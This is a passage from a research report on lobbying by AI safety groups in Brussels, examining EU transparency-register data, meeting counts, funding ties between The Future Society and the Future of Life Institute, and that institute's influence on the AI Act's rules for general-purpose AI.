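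Three of The Future Society's five meetings took place between early October and the end of November 2023, in the last weeks before negotiators agreed on the AI Act. The other two came after the deal and concerned how the Commission would apply the Act. The records list no high-level meeting on AI in the first two and a half years after the Commission proposed the Act. The group may have had no such access in that period, or it may have focused on MEPs and on the officials who drafted the text, whose meetings the Commission did not publish at the time. The subject lines for autumn 2023 contain little more than the name of the law, so they don't show what the group asked for.

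### What the Future of Life Institute declares

LobbyFacts shows no lobbying costs for non-commercial organisations, which don't have to declare any. The Future of Life Institute's published figure for its spending on EU advocacy, €446,619 for 2024, comes from a different part of the form.

Besides the financial fields, the register has a free-text box, "Complementary Information", where an organisation can comment on its staff figures. The institute used it to give its own figure for annual spending on EU advocacy, which it said covered staff salaries and the consultancy Dentons Global Advisors. This report relies on a second-hand quotation of the passage in Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute* (2026), a page on an online reference site. The page records that a language model compared the site's figure with the text of the entry on 31 March 2026.

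The Future Society used the same box to explain whose working time its staff figure covered, and gave no sum of money. The institute disclosed more than the rules require by giving a figure of €446,619. Users who sort organisations by declared lobbying costs will not see this figure, because the software reads only the financial field. It is also not strictly comparable with a company's declaration, because the institute chose what to include.

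The same check shows how quickly register figures go out of date. Longterm Wiki had previously recorded five lobbyists (2.5 FTE) and three passes to Parliament's buildings. The text it checked in March 2026 listed six lobbyists (3.25 FTE) and no current passes. Both sets may have been correct when they were copied.

Secondary copies of the entry also give June 2021 as the institute's registration date and seven as its number of high-level Commission meetings, but neither figure is confirmed. The Future Society also shows seven meetings, though going through the individual entries reduces that total to five. The institute's total can't be corrected in the same way because only the number is available, so even if it is correct, it doesn't establish that the two groups had the same access.

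The Future of Life Institute's use of a consultancy, Dentons Global Advisors (now DGA Group), adds another difficulty. LobbyFacts' *DGA Group Europe SA* (2025) lists 73 lobbyists and dozens of clients. The institute was one of those clients and paid between €100,000 and €199,999 in 2023 for work on the AI Act alone. If the fee stayed in that bracket in 2024, it made up 22 to 45 per cent of the institute's declared spending on EU advocacy.

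The consultancy had two high-level meetings on AI while the Act was under negotiation, one with Vestager's cabinet on 18 July 2023 and one with Jourová's on 13 November 2023. Stengg attended both, as did other lobbyists. The entries don't show which client the firm was representing. Three organisations on its client list for that year had the AI Act among their files: the institute, the social media company Pinterest, and ISACA, an association for professionals in IT auditing and security.

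So the institute may have attended twice or not at all. If it attended under its own name, the same meetings should also appear on its card, and adding the two cards together would count them twice. If the consultants went alone on its behalf, its own card understates its access. According to the EU Transparency Register's *Actualité* news page, the register now automatically compares the financial information that clients and consultancies provide. This should expose mismatched payments, but it won't show whom a consultant represented at a particular meeting.

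An organisation can declare zero staff time for lobbying and still meet politicians, as the institute's entry in Germany's lobbying register shows. For 2025, Bundestag's *Future of Life Institute* (2026) lists €0 spent on lobbying the German parliament and government, and 0.00 FTE. It also names three people who lobby directly, including Tegmark, and describes occasional events and direct meetings with politicians, particularly members of the Bundestag. Most likely, nobody spent enough time on this to amount to a measurable fraction of a job.

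### The figures side by side

The table below gives the available figures for each group and the date or year each applies to. "Unconfirmed" means the figure comes only from secondary copies of the register. "Not found" means no reliable figure has turned up, though the group may still be registered or have had meetings.

| Group | Joined EU register | Lobbying staff | Money | High-level meetings | Management-level meetings since January 2025 |
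|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Future Society | 11 September 2018 | 2 FTE, four people (September 2024) | Total budget €1,990,992 (2023) | 7 listed, probably 6 (to September 2024) | Not found |
| Future of Life Institute | June 2021 (unconfirmed) | 3.25 FTE, six people (March 2026) | EU advocacy €446,619 (2024); donations received about €38.5 million (2025) | 7 (unconfirmed, undated) | Not found |
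| Centre for the Governance of AI | Not found | 1.1 FTE (unconfirmed, undated) | Not found | 1 (unconfirmed, undated) | Not found |
| Centre for Future Generations | Not found | Not found; 35 FTE in the whole organisation (2025) | Total spending €7,282,136 (2025) | Total not found; one known, on biotechnology (2025) | Not found |
| ControlAI | No entry found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
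| Pour Demain | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| SaferAI | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| PauseAI | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |

The money column is not a sound basis for ranking the groups because it mixes a budget, a voluntary estimate of advocacy costs, a year's donations and a year's spending. Non-commercial organisations spend only a "mere fraction" of their budgets on EU lobbying, according to Integrity Watch EU's *Lobbyists* tool. The donations that the Future of Life Institute reported in Germany for 2025, for example, were about 86 times what it said it had spent on EU advocacy the year before.

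The staff figures can also mislead, since much of what looks like a Brussels lobby is part-time work, some of it done elsewhere. The Centre for Future Generations employs the equivalent of 35 full-time people, but that includes researchers, event organisers and accountants. The Future Society's figure of 2 full-time equivalents covers only time spent on EU policy, divided among four people, including the executive director, none of whom worked on it full time. The Future Society also gave its Boston headquarters as the address of its EU office.

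ControlAI has no entry in the EU register. It joined the German register on 19 January 2026 and declared no spending or staff time on lobbying there for 2025 (Bundestag, 2026). This fits its plan to expand into more G7 countries, and suggests that it has no EU entry because it has not lobbied in Brussels so far. An unregistered organisation may still be active, however. Dataharvest's *Investigating EU lobbying* (2025), a presentation for journalists, describes how the think tank MCC Brussels operated without registering until Corporate Europe Observatory complained and the register's Secretariat opened an investigation.

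Since January 2025, Commission managers have not been allowed to meet unregistered lobbyists, so a missing registration is now stronger evidence that a group has not met them. If ControlAI or PauseAI really has no entry, either it has had no such meeting since then or an official has broken the rules. It could still have met MEPs or Commission staff below head of unit, or joined a registered ally's meeting without being named.

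The most serious gap is the empty column for management-level meetings, which are the most likely to involve the people who supervise AI models day to day. LobbyFacts collects these meetings but lists them together with meetings with commissioners, cabinets and directors-general. On Agora's card from February 2025, the total still appears under the old heading, "High-level Commission meetings". A total copied from a card in 2026 may therefore combine both kinds. To separate them, a researcher has to open the list and sort the entries by each official's job title.

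### How much access this amounts to

Five meetings on AI in six years on the register seems like very few. Agora, the climate think tank, had 32 entries by February 2025, more than four times The Future Society's total. It also reached more senior people, with three entries that include a commissioner and four that include a director-general. But Agora is much larger, with 6.95 full-time equivalents working on EU policy and a budget of €11.6 million in 2023, and it had been on the register since 2016.

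In the twelve months from October 2023, however, The Future Society had five meetings with cabinet staff, all on AI, while Agora had only two entries, which may be duplicates. More than half of Agora's entries date from 2021 and 2022, when the Commission was working on its "Fit for 55" climate laws and on REPowerEU, its plan for replacing Russian fuel. Both organisations got most of their meetings when their subject was at the top of the agenda. A small group with relevant expertise could apparently meet cabinet staff about as often as a much bigger one, if the timing was right.

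Most registered organisations have few recorded meetings with the Commission. According to Kergueno, 500 organisations account for 47 per cent of all meetings in the current term. If that share applies to the 27,523 entries in the Commission's log up to April 2026, the remaining 16,800 or so organisations on the register averaged fewer than one entry each, even with managers' meetings included. Many of them may never have asked for a meeting. Still, The Future Society's five high-level meetings within nine months, counted under narrower rules that left out managers' meetings, put it well above the ordinary registrant and well below the organisations that officials see every few weeks.

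These meetings all took place under the previous Commission, and conditions have since become less favourable to non-profits. The Good Lobby's *Who gets access to the EU Commission* (2026) cites a Table.Media analysis in which NGOs' share of cabinet members' meetings with lobbyists fell from 22 per cent during Ursula von der Leyen's first term as Commission president to 16 per cent in 2025. Kergueno also puts the NGO share of Commission meetings at 16 per cent, and says it has stayed constant during the current term. The 2023 and 2024 counts can't show whether AI safety groups followed this trend, so they aren't a reliable estimate of the groups' access in 2026.

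### Money that links the groups

The Future Society's card also shows that five funders gave the group €1,921,000 in 2023, or 96 per cent of its budget for the year.

| Funder | Amount in 2023 | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| DALHAP Investments Limited | €750,000 | 38% |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | €377,000 | 19% |
| Future of Life Institute | €365,000 | 18% |
| Laidir Foundation | €274,000 | 14% |
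| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | €155,000 | 8% |

In the year the AI Act negotiations ended, the institute supplied nearly a fifth of The Future Society's budget. These are the two best-documented safety groups in Brussels. They have separate register entries, and The Future Society states in its entry that it belongs to no network and represents only its own interests, which may well be true. The entry doesn't give the grant's purpose. The Future Society also works outside the EU and runs an annual conference, the Athens Roundtable, so the money may not have paid for any lobbying in Brussels. Funders also tend to choose organisations they already agree with, so similar positions would not prove that the grant had influenced them.

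A researcher counting how often cabinet staff heard from people worried about advanced AI can reasonably include every meeting, whoever paid the visitor's salary. But a researcher who wants to show that a demand had broad support can't treat the institute and The Future Society as fully independent, given the link between them. An official who hears the same argument from both may think they reached it separately. The same problem arises on a larger scale when companies speak both for themselves and through trade associations they finance.

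A reader could easily miss the connection. The grant appears on the recipient's card. The register's threshold for naming a funder is a tenth of the recipient's budget, which came to about €199,000 for The Future Society. The group named the McGovern foundation even though that grant fell below the threshold. For an organisation with the budget of the Centre for Future Generations, the threshold would be about €728,000, so a grant of €365,000 could go unmentioned. The rule therefore works best for identifying the funders of small groups.

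A named funder may not be the original source of the money. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation manages charitable funds for other donors, and The Future Society's register entry doesn't identify the donor behind the €377,000. The European Court of Auditors was worried about a similar weakness, although in this case the group followed the disclosure rules and still named only an intermediary.

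The Future of Life Institute depended almost entirely on one donor in 2025. Its entry in the Bundestag's lobby register shows about €38.5 million in donations that year, all but roughly €30,000 of it from the Lightcone Foundation, which placed no restrictions on how the institute could use the money. The grant to The Future Society was made two years earlier, so it can't have come from this money.

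## The Future of Life Institute and the rules for general-purpose AI, 2021–2023

The Future of Life Institute has few recorded meetings with the Commission. Yet according to a summary by the Armenian news site NEWS.am, Politico reported in late 2022 that the institute had influenced some of the most controversial parts of the AI Act over the previous year, and that Google and Microsoft had lost arguments to it. If this is right, a count of meetings can badly understate a small group's influence.

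Politico's best-placed named source was Kai Zenner. He runs the office of Axel Voss, a German MEP from the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), and took part in the technical negotiations on the Act, according to Tech Policy Press' short biography, *Kai Zenner*. Zenner called the institute's staff "rather pragmatic", credited them with legal and technical expertise, and found them "sometimes a bit too worried about technology". In the remarks that NEWS.am quotes, he doesn't say that the institute changed the text. The stronger claim is the journalist's, and NEWS.am may have altered its emphasis in paraphrasing it.

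### What the institute asked for

Mark Brakel, a former Dutch diplomat, joined the institute in May 2021, a few weeks after the Commission proposed the Act. He and Risto Uuk, a policy researcher, were still its only EU staff in January 2022, when they answered questions on an online forum (*AMA*). The team had grown to three by the time of the Politico article.

The institute took an interest in the law before it had a Brussels team. *EU AI Act*, the institute's page on its work in this area, includes an open letter from European AI researchers that came out before the law was proposed. The institute's first position paper followed on 4 August 2021. A reader's summary, *FutureOfLifeInstitute2021PositionPaperAIAct*, lists the paper's three main recommendations: account for AI's full and future risks, strengthen fundamental rights and boost European innovation.

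The demand that later attracted attention concerned general-purpose AI. The Commission's proposal sorted AI systems mainly by their use, so software for screening job applicants was high-risk and a spam filter was not. A model that can translate, write code and answer medical questions has no single purpose, and its developer would have had few duties under the proposal. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) compared later attempts to cover such systems to fitting "a square peg into a round hole".

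In March 2022 the institute published draft legal text that an MEP's office could have pasted into an amendment. Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022) contained three new articles on general-purpose AI:

- Article 4a would have made providers meet the Act's standards on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) in full, and its other high-risk requirements "to the fullest extent possible". They would also have had to assess foreseeable misuse, keep checking for new risks and register their systems in an EU database.
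- Article 4b would have required an outside body to assess each system before it went on the market.
- Article 4c would have treated the original developer as the responsible provider by default, while letting companies that adapted the system become providers too.

In giving its reasons, the institute wrote about a language model's bias against Muslims and about small European firms that would have to answer for flaws in American systems they couldn't inspect. These arguments had little to do with human extinction, its best-known concern, and were likely to appeal to MEPs who had no interest in long-term risks. According to NEWS.am's summary, the group played on European fears of American and Chinese dominance in technology.

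The institute's other main demand was a wider ban on manipulative AI. The Commission wanted to prohibit systems that use "subliminal" techniques to distort someone's behaviour and cause physical or psychological harm. The institute's *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2022) recommended dropping the subliminal condition, which Brakel told Politico would create loopholes, and adding harm to society to the harms covered. The March paper gave the targeting of voters in the Brexit referendum as an example of such harm.

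The same March paper also covered eight other topics, including whistleblowers, regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of new systems) and the right to complain. An account of the institute's influence that covers only general-purpose AI and manipulation therefore leaves out most of its requests, and may include only the successful ones.

### How the institute worked

Brakel and Uuk said they coordinated with other technology non-profits in Brussels. They had backed a joint statement by European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of groups concerned with privacy and other rights online. Uuk and Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties also argued in an opinion article, *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* (2022), that the first Council draft failed to deal with the harms of general-purpose systems.

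The Future of Life Institute also set up a website that published drafts of the Act and analysis of them. *The AI Act* (Uuk 2021), a page that the institute has since updated, says the site's newsletter, which Uuk wrote, now has more than 40,000 subscribers. The page calls it the "go-to resource for EU policymakers". That is the institute's own description, and the current figure doesn't show how many officials read the newsletter in 2022. Still, the site let the institute supply policymakers with information without asking for a meeting. Bouwen regards information as what groups provide in exchange for access.

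The institute also gained access through public events. On 21 March 2022 its president, Max Tegmark, spoke by video link at a hearing in Parliament. In *FLI March 2022 Newsletter*, Jones (2022) called the appearance the institute's debut there. Tegmark mainly asked that general-purpose systems comply with Article 15.

### From exclusion to Article 28b

The Act's treatment of general-purpose AI changed several times in two years. In the Council, the member state holding the rotating six-month presidency drafts the compromise texts.

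| Date | Text | General-purpose AI | What the institute had recently done |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | No provision | Open letter; comments on the Commission's earlier White Paper |
| 29 November 2021 | First Council draft (Slovenia) | Named, but outside the Act unless part of a high-risk use | Position paper, 4 August |
| 13 May 2022 | Later Council draft (France) | Covered, with lighter duties than high-risk systems | Draft articles and hearing, March; workshop for MEPs' assistants, shortly before the draft |
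| December 2022 | Council position | Covered, but the Commission would set the duties later | Joint letter with other non-profits, October |
| June 2023 | Parliament position | Duties for developers in the Act itself (Article 28b) | Open letter calling for a pause in AI development, March |

The Commission had deliberately left out general-purpose AI systems. Schyns (2023) obtained Council minutes for Corporate Europe Observatory's *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*. They show that the Commission saw no need to define these systems, "as only high-risk use is regulated".

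The first Council draft to mention general-purpose AI excluded it from the scope of the rules, which was the opposite of what the institute wanted. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reproduces the wording. The institute's position paper may have helped to put the subject on the agenda, but the presidency also had written comments from 18 governments, according to a progress report by the Council of the EU.

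France reversed this in May 2022. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) shows that the new draft deleted the Slovenian article and added Articles 4a to 4c, which covered general-purpose systems that others might use for high-risk purposes. *FLI May 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) says providers would have to show appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which was Tegmark's main request, and maintain a risk management system. But the institute had wanted an outside assessor, and the draft let providers check their own compliance, which Schyns describes as "internal control".

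The French text and the institute's both number the new articles 4a to 4c, and both define general-purpose AI by its "generally applicable functions", with image and speech recognition as the example. The institute probably borrowed the definition from the Council rather than the other way round, because that phrase and most of the rest of the institute's definition were already in the Slovenian draft of November 2021. It is less clear who first thought of the numbering. Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) mentions that the French presidency was already considering a move to Article 4a, but that paper dates from May, two months after the institute had first used the number.

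The final Council position was weaker than the French draft. Governments agreed that the Commission would later adapt the duties for general-purpose systems through implementing acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under an existing law (Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*). Schyns estimated that this would delay the question by at least a year and a half.

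Parliament's position of June 2023 went much further. Article 28b applied to "foundation models", large models that are trained on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. Developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks before release and register each model in an EU database. The institute had asked for much the same in March 2022, though Parliament didn't adopt its demand for a compulsory outside assessment. Parliament kept the word "subliminal" in the ban on manipulation but added deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques. It also extended the ban to cover harm to groups of people, which is narrower than the institute's "society at large".

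### The companies on the other side

Technology companies wanted the duties to fall on whoever adapted a general-purpose system for a risky use. Marian Croak, a Google vice-president, argued for this in April 2022 at a Politico event that Google sponsored. Voss and Parliament's co-rapporteur, Brando Benifei, were also on the programme. In July, Google told the Commission in a paper that such systems "are not themselves high-risk". Microsoft wrote to the Czech government, which held the presidency after France, to say that the Act needed no specific section on general-purpose systems.

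In September 2022 the software industry association BSA circulated a letter urging the EU to reject the proposals. The head of the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, told Schyns that large companies had asked some of its members to sign. The alliance advised them not to, arguing, as the institute did, that leaving the original developers out of the rules would shift compliance costs to small firms. Allied for Startups, whose sponsors include Google, Microsoft and Meta, signed the letter. It says its sponsors have no vote on its positions.

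The US government also objected that month, warning the Czech presidency in an informal paper that risk-management duties for every provider would be "very burdensome, technically difficult, and in some cases impossible". Google had written in July that some of the requirements "would be difficult or impossible to meet in practice". Washington may have been repeating Google's argument, or both may have found the same fault in the draft independently.

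Schyns concluded in February 2023 that the industry was winning, and expected the final negotiations to produce no strict obligations for general-purpose AI. About three months earlier, Politico had described Google and Microsoft as losing. Both accounts are defensible, depending on the baseline. The Council's text was a gain for the institute compared with the Commission's proposal, which had no provision on these systems, but a gain for the companies compared with the French draft, which would have imposed duties directly.

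The same difficulty affects individual amendments. Renew, the liberal group in Parliament, proposed that the original developers should "only have to comply" with the rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Schyns treats this as close to the industry's position, since Greens and left-wing MEPs wanted to classify systems with undetermined uses as high-risk. But those rules are the Article 15 standards that Tegmark had presented to Parliament as the main way to make the Act future-proof. An analyst could therefore count Renew's amendment as a success for either side.

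### Other explanations for the change

The release of ChatGPT, the most obvious alternative explanation to the institute's lobbying, can't explain the French draft, which came out more than six months before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. But language models and image generators were already attracting attention. The Mozilla Foundation's *How the EU can take on general purpose AI* lists GPT-3, DALL·E and Stable Diffusion among the systems people had been hearing about, and describes their treatment under the Act as hotly debated.

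ChatGPT matters much more to Article 28b. Early in 2023, Parliament's negotiators set general-purpose AI aside for separate discussion, and a few months later Parliament adopted detailed duties. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* recounts a newspaper interview in which Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's main drafter inside the Commission, blamed ChatGPT for "enormous time pressure" and "apocalyptic scenarios" in the negotiations. Corporate Europe Observatory had expected a postponement, but it too later described the launch, in *Coded for Privileged Access*, as the moment that put these systems firmly on the agenda.

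The institute may have added to this pressure. In March 2023 it published an open letter, signed by Elon Musk among others, that called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. On 17 April both co-rapporteurs and several shadow rapporteurs asked the Commission and the US president to convene a global AI summit, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European Parliament co-rapporteurs call for a high-level global summit*. The timing suggests that the letter may have influenced them, but the MEPs had also been watching the new AI products, and a summit is a much milder request than a pause.

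Other non-profits wanted the Act to cover general-purpose AI. At the March 2022 hearing, Catelijne Muller, president of the Dutch organisation ALLAI, compared such systems to chemicals, whose makers remain responsible even when they don't know how customers will use them. In its papers, the institute credits ALLAI with the argument about small firms. In April 2023, researchers from the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute and the Mozilla Foundation published a brief against any exemption, which more than 50 others also signed (AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act*).

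It's hard to separate the institute's contribution from that of its allies, because it worked with some of them and may have brought others to the subject. In January 2022 Brakel and Uuk thought the biggest bottleneck was that very few people worked on the issues they cared about. If they were right, the institute mattered more in 2021 and early 2022 than the long list of later supporters suggests. But they were recruiting at the time, which gave them a reason to describe the field as empty.

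Some of the MEPs may not have needed persuading. At the hearing the other co-rapporteur, Dragoș Tudorache of Renew, said that the Act should have "as few exclusions as possible". According to NEWS.am's summary, he also pushed for a more comprehensive ban on manipulation. Voss had suggested a version of the institute's approach to general-purpose AI in an early draft opinion for Parliament's legal affairs committee, as the institute acknowledged in its March 2022 paper. Zenner, who praised the institute to Politico, was therefore working for an MEP who had already moved towards its position. The published papers don't show whether the institute persuaded Voss's office during 2021 or found an office that already agreed.

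The institute had reasons to appear effective, since it depends on donors and was hiring. Its May 2022 newsletter announced the French draft under the headline "France backs major FLI position" and noted that the institute had advocated the change since the Commission's first draft. Both statements could be true even if France decided for its own reasons. The watchdog had the opposite incentive, because evidence that companies are winning helps its campaign against corporate lobbying.

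The institute's strongest claim to influence is that it raised the issue early and supplied usable text when most organised lobbying on general-purpose AI came from companies. It probably made the French draft somewhat more likely, but no public evidence shows that France would otherwise have left these systems out. The case for crediting it with Article 28b is weaker, because many others were demanding action by then.

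### What the logs recorded

For her report, Schyns also had Parliament's meeting records collected on 16 January 2023 and searched for mentions of AI. MEPs had logged 1,012 such meetings with 551 organisations. Of these meetings, 565 (56 per cent) were with companies and trade associations, and 257 were with civil society, academics and think tanks.

| Organisation | Meetings with MEPs on AI |
|---|---|
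| Google | 28 |
| BEUC (European consumer organisation) | 18 |
| Microsoft | 14 |
| Siemens | 12 |
| European Digital Rights (EDRi) | 11 |
| Meta | 10 |
| AlgorithmWatch, Bosch, DOT Europe, Huawei | 9 each |

The Future of Life Institute isn't in this top ten, so it had at most nine logged meetings. The average was below two per organisation, so the institute could have been unusually active and still missed the list. The list does include some of its allies, such as EDRi, which may have presented positions the institute shared.

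The count supports one part of Politico's account, that a much larger corporate lobby opposed the institute. It also shows that Google's lead in meetings had not kept general-purpose AI out of the Council's text. But the count covers only meetings with MEPs, and Google was also talking to governments and the Commission. The institute's meetings with the Commission are undated, so they can't be matched to any draft.

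Even the MEPs' records were incomplete. Some of the few MEPs who had to publish their meetings at the time did so only after Schyns contacted them. Two shadow rapporteurs from the far-right Identity and Democracy group reported none. MEPs' assistants had no duty to publish, although one told Schyns that assistants and political advisers "do the drafting". The institute had targeted these staff. In spring 2022, it and the law professor Lilian Edwards ran a workshop for parliamentary assistants, and Zenner, another of its contacts, was an adviser to an MEP. MEPs could have fully complied with the 2022 rules without logging either contact.

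The largest gap in the EU logs concerns the Council, where general-purpose AI first entered the text. The logs don't cover contacts with member states, whether by the institute or by companies. Brakel and Uuk said in January 2022 that they had engaged with France, Sweden, Estonia, Belgium and the Netherlands, among others, and that the countries due to hold the presidency were especially important. France held it at the time. The institute also joined Germany's lobbying register that month, according to the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026). Minutes of a Commission meeting record Facebook saying it was in touch with member states about the Act.

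Schyns got some of her documents through Sweden's permanent representation in Brussels. A request to the French authorities for their drafting papers from early 2022 might show whether officials had read the institute's proposed articles before writing their own.

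## The 2023 count of meetings on AI, and the deal that followed

In autumn 2023 Corporate Europe Observatory, the watchdog behind Schyns's figures, counted meetings on AI again. Parliament, the Council and the Commission were in trilogues on the AI Act and had not yet agreed on the rules for general-purpose AI. The watchdog published the results in November in *Byte by byte*, and they are the most cited figures on lobbying over the Act. They are also unusually easy to test, because the negotiators reached a deal a few weeks later.

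### How the watchdog counted

The figures for Parliament come from Parltrack, a project that copies data from Parliament's website. On 12 October 2023 it collected records of 51,846 published meetings between MEPs and lobbyists, 12,924 of them from that year. The watchdog counted a meeting as about AI if its title, or the field for related files, contained "artificial intelligence" or a similar phrase in any language. It used public information to sort the lobbyists into academia and research, civil society, industry, public bodies and trade associations, and left the category blank if it found nothing.

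| Meetings on AI in 2023 | MEPs | Senior Commission officials |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 277 | 97 |
| With industry and trade associations | 185 (67%) | 84 (87%) |
| With civil society | About one in ten | 12 (12%) |
| With academia and research | Not given | 1 (1%) |
| With Google | Not given, but among the most | 10 |
| With OpenAI | 7 | Not given |

The watchdog rounds the industry shares down to 66 and 86 per cent. From 2019 to 2022, industry had 56 per cent of MEPs' meetings on AI and civil society had 13 per cent, so the gap had widened by 2023. Parliament's busiest month was March 2023, with 67 meetings, when the co-rapporteurs proposed classifying systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk. Meetings at the Commission peaked in June and July, just after Parliament adopted its position.

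The published method covers only Parliament. For the Commission, the watchdog gives totals but no search terms or cut-off date. Its three categories add up to 97, so it seems to have put each meeting in a single category, even if companies and charities attended together.

In March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) put industry's share of the Commission's high-level meetings on AI in 2023 at 78 per cent, and didn't explain why the figure had fallen from 86. It may have extended the count to the end of the year. In that case, at least ten of the added meetings must have been with someone other than industry, compared with 13 in the whole of the earlier period. Non-profits and academics would then have had much better access late in the year, when The Future Society had its meetings. Alternatively, the group may have reclassified eight of the original meetings as non-industry.

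The figures also changed meaning as people repeated them. A joint press release by three watchdogs, which Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) published the day before Parliament's final vote, states that 78 per cent of senior officials met industry, but the original figure was 78 per cent of meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory's press release for the original study describes the MEPs' meetings as "on the AI Act", although the search would also have picked up meetings about AI in hospitals or AI and copyright.

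### What the search could miss

The 277 meetings are about 2 per cent of those that MEPs logged in 2023. If just one in a hundred of the other 12,647 was about AI, the search missed 126 meetings, and the true total was about 45 per cent higher.

Missed meetings change the industry share only if companies' meetings are easier or harder to find than other meetings. They may well be harder to find. A large technology company has an interest in many EU laws and can raise several in one meeting, which an assistant might then log under a general title. An AI safety group has one subject, so the titles of its meetings are likely to include "AI". The search could therefore have understated industry's lead over safety groups.

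The count also leaves out most of the officials who worked on the text, because they had no duty to publish their meetings in 2023. To fill this gap, the watchdog's researcher and campaigner Bram Vranken (2023), in *Meetings on the AI Act*, asked the Commission on 25 May for records of all contacts on the Act between outside interests and three units of DG Connect, the Commission's digital department. The Commission missed its first deadline of 16 June and several later ones, including an extended deadline of 10 November. The trilogues were almost over by the time it sent 16 attachments.

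Corporate Europe Observatory wants the EU to restrict lobbying by large technology companies, and it published the figures while negotiations were still under way. *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, Vranken's opinion article in Social Europe based on the figures, compared the companies to the tobacco industry. This is a reason to be careful with the watchdog's conclusions, but it hardly affects the count. The watchdog released the Parliament data, so anyone can check its coding, and the margin at the Commission is too wide for a few disputed cases to matter. Moving 20 of the 84 industry meetings to other categories would still leave industry with two-thirds of the meetings.

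### Who counts as industry

The watchdog's requests for documents name some of the companies behind the industry total. A second request, *Meetings on the AI Act* (Vranken, 2023), covers six meetings that Commissioner Margrethe Vestager or her cabinet held between March and May 2023. The list includes OpenAI, Google, Universal Music and IFPI, the record industry's trade association. Google, Microsoft and Meta were fighting a rule that would make developers disclose the copyrighted material in their training data. Record companies own such material, so they had good reason to want the rule.

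The next request, *Vestager cabinet meetings on AI Act* (Vranken, 2023), was filed at the end of August and lists ten more meetings from June and early July. They were with Meta, Amazon, Google, Salesforce, Workday, Snap, eBay, Dell, an investment firm, and VDE, a German institute that tests and certifies products. A certification body might gain business from compulsory outside checks on AI, which were one of the Future of Life Institute's demands.

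Other companies were mainly worried about which uses of AI the Act would label high-risk. Uber complained to the Commission that all AI used in employment would get the label, and Snap objected to applying it to software that sorts people by biometric features. So the 84 meetings can't all count as lobbying against rules for general-purpose AI, and it is unknown how many do.

### How many of the twelve were safety groups

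"Civil society" covers at least as wide a range. Safety groups share the label with consumer organisations and with digital-rights groups, whose main concerns are privacy, discrimination and other fundamental rights. They agreed on some things, including that the companies developing advanced models should face binding rules. *Byte by byte* itself draws on a report by The Future Society for its account of those models' risks.

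Their priorities differed, though. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Trilogues* (2023), a paper for the negotiators, put general-purpose AI first and included a section on third-party assessment. More than a hundred civil society organisations signed a statement about a "dangerous loophole" that would let companies decide for themselves whether their systems were high-risk. In October the negotiators were considering a special tier of duties for "very capable" models, the kind that safety groups worry about most. The consumer organisation BEUC called the approach to sorting models "unclear and complex", according to Agence Europe's *BEUC concerned about outcome of potential final round of inter-institutional negotiations*.

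The watchdog doesn't name the civil-society organisations that took part in the twelve meetings at the Commission, but other records narrow down how many of those meetings could have been with safety groups.

LobbyFacts lists three meetings on the AI Act for The Future Society in 2023, on 6 October, 23 November and 30 November. The two in November almost certainly came too late to be counted. *Byte by byte* mentions that France, Germany and Italy were resisting rules for foundation models, but not the three governments' joint paper, which was in the news by 20 November, so the watchdog had probably finished writing before then. If its Commission data stop on 12 October, as its Parliament data do, the 6 October meeting falls within the period, but the cabinet may not have published it yet.

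The Future of Life Institute's seven high-level meetings and the one meeting attributed to the Centre for the Governance of AI are undated, and both counts are unconfirmed.

| Group | Fewest possible | Most possible |
|---|---|---|
| The Future Society | 0 | 1 |
| Future of Life Institute | 0 | 7 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 0 | 9 |

The upper figure is very unlikely, because it requires all of the institute's meetings since 2021 to have been about AI and to have taken place in roughly the first ten months of 2023. If the meetings were spread evenly over the years, one or two would fall in that period, though 2023 was probably busier than most years. A rough guess is two to four meetings for all the safety groups together, and even nine would be fewer than Google had alone.

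The industry total may also include meetings held on behalf of a safety group. Dentons Global Advisors, the consultancy that the Future of Life Institute paid to work on the AI Act, met Vestager's cabinet about AI on 18 July 2023. The watchdog would probably have classed a consultancy as industry, whichever client it represented.

### The lobbying that the count did not cover

In the second half of 2023, the companies lobbied governments as well as the Commission. The watchdog got some of the companies' papers from the Swedish government through freedom-of-information requests. In September, Google told member states that the law should cover only the most capable foundation models, and only "when they are deployed for high-risk uses". Microsoft wanted to remove references to independent experts. Meta sent a 134-page table that copied the format of the negotiators' own working document and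 put its suggested wording in the column where the agreed text would go.

One of the Microsoft papers is dated 13 October and argues for limiting the duties to the most capable category of models. The public first learned on 17 October that negotiators were considering such tiers. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that Microsoft had inside knowledge of the talks, which is probably right. A paper that responds within days to a confidential proposal is better evidence of useful access than ten logged meetings. Google, by contrast, asked the negotiators to reject the tier for advanced models.

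According to the watchdog, two European start-ups, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, played the largest role in the final weeks, and their lobbying "tipped the scales". Between June and November 2023, Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz. In its lobbying papers, the company argued for regulating the uses of AI rather than the models, and the German government took up the same argument. Mistral's main lobbyist was Cédric O, who had called for more regulation of AI while he was France's secretary of state for digital affairs, a post he held until 2022. After joining Mistral, he wrote that the rules for foundation models would be "counterproductive".

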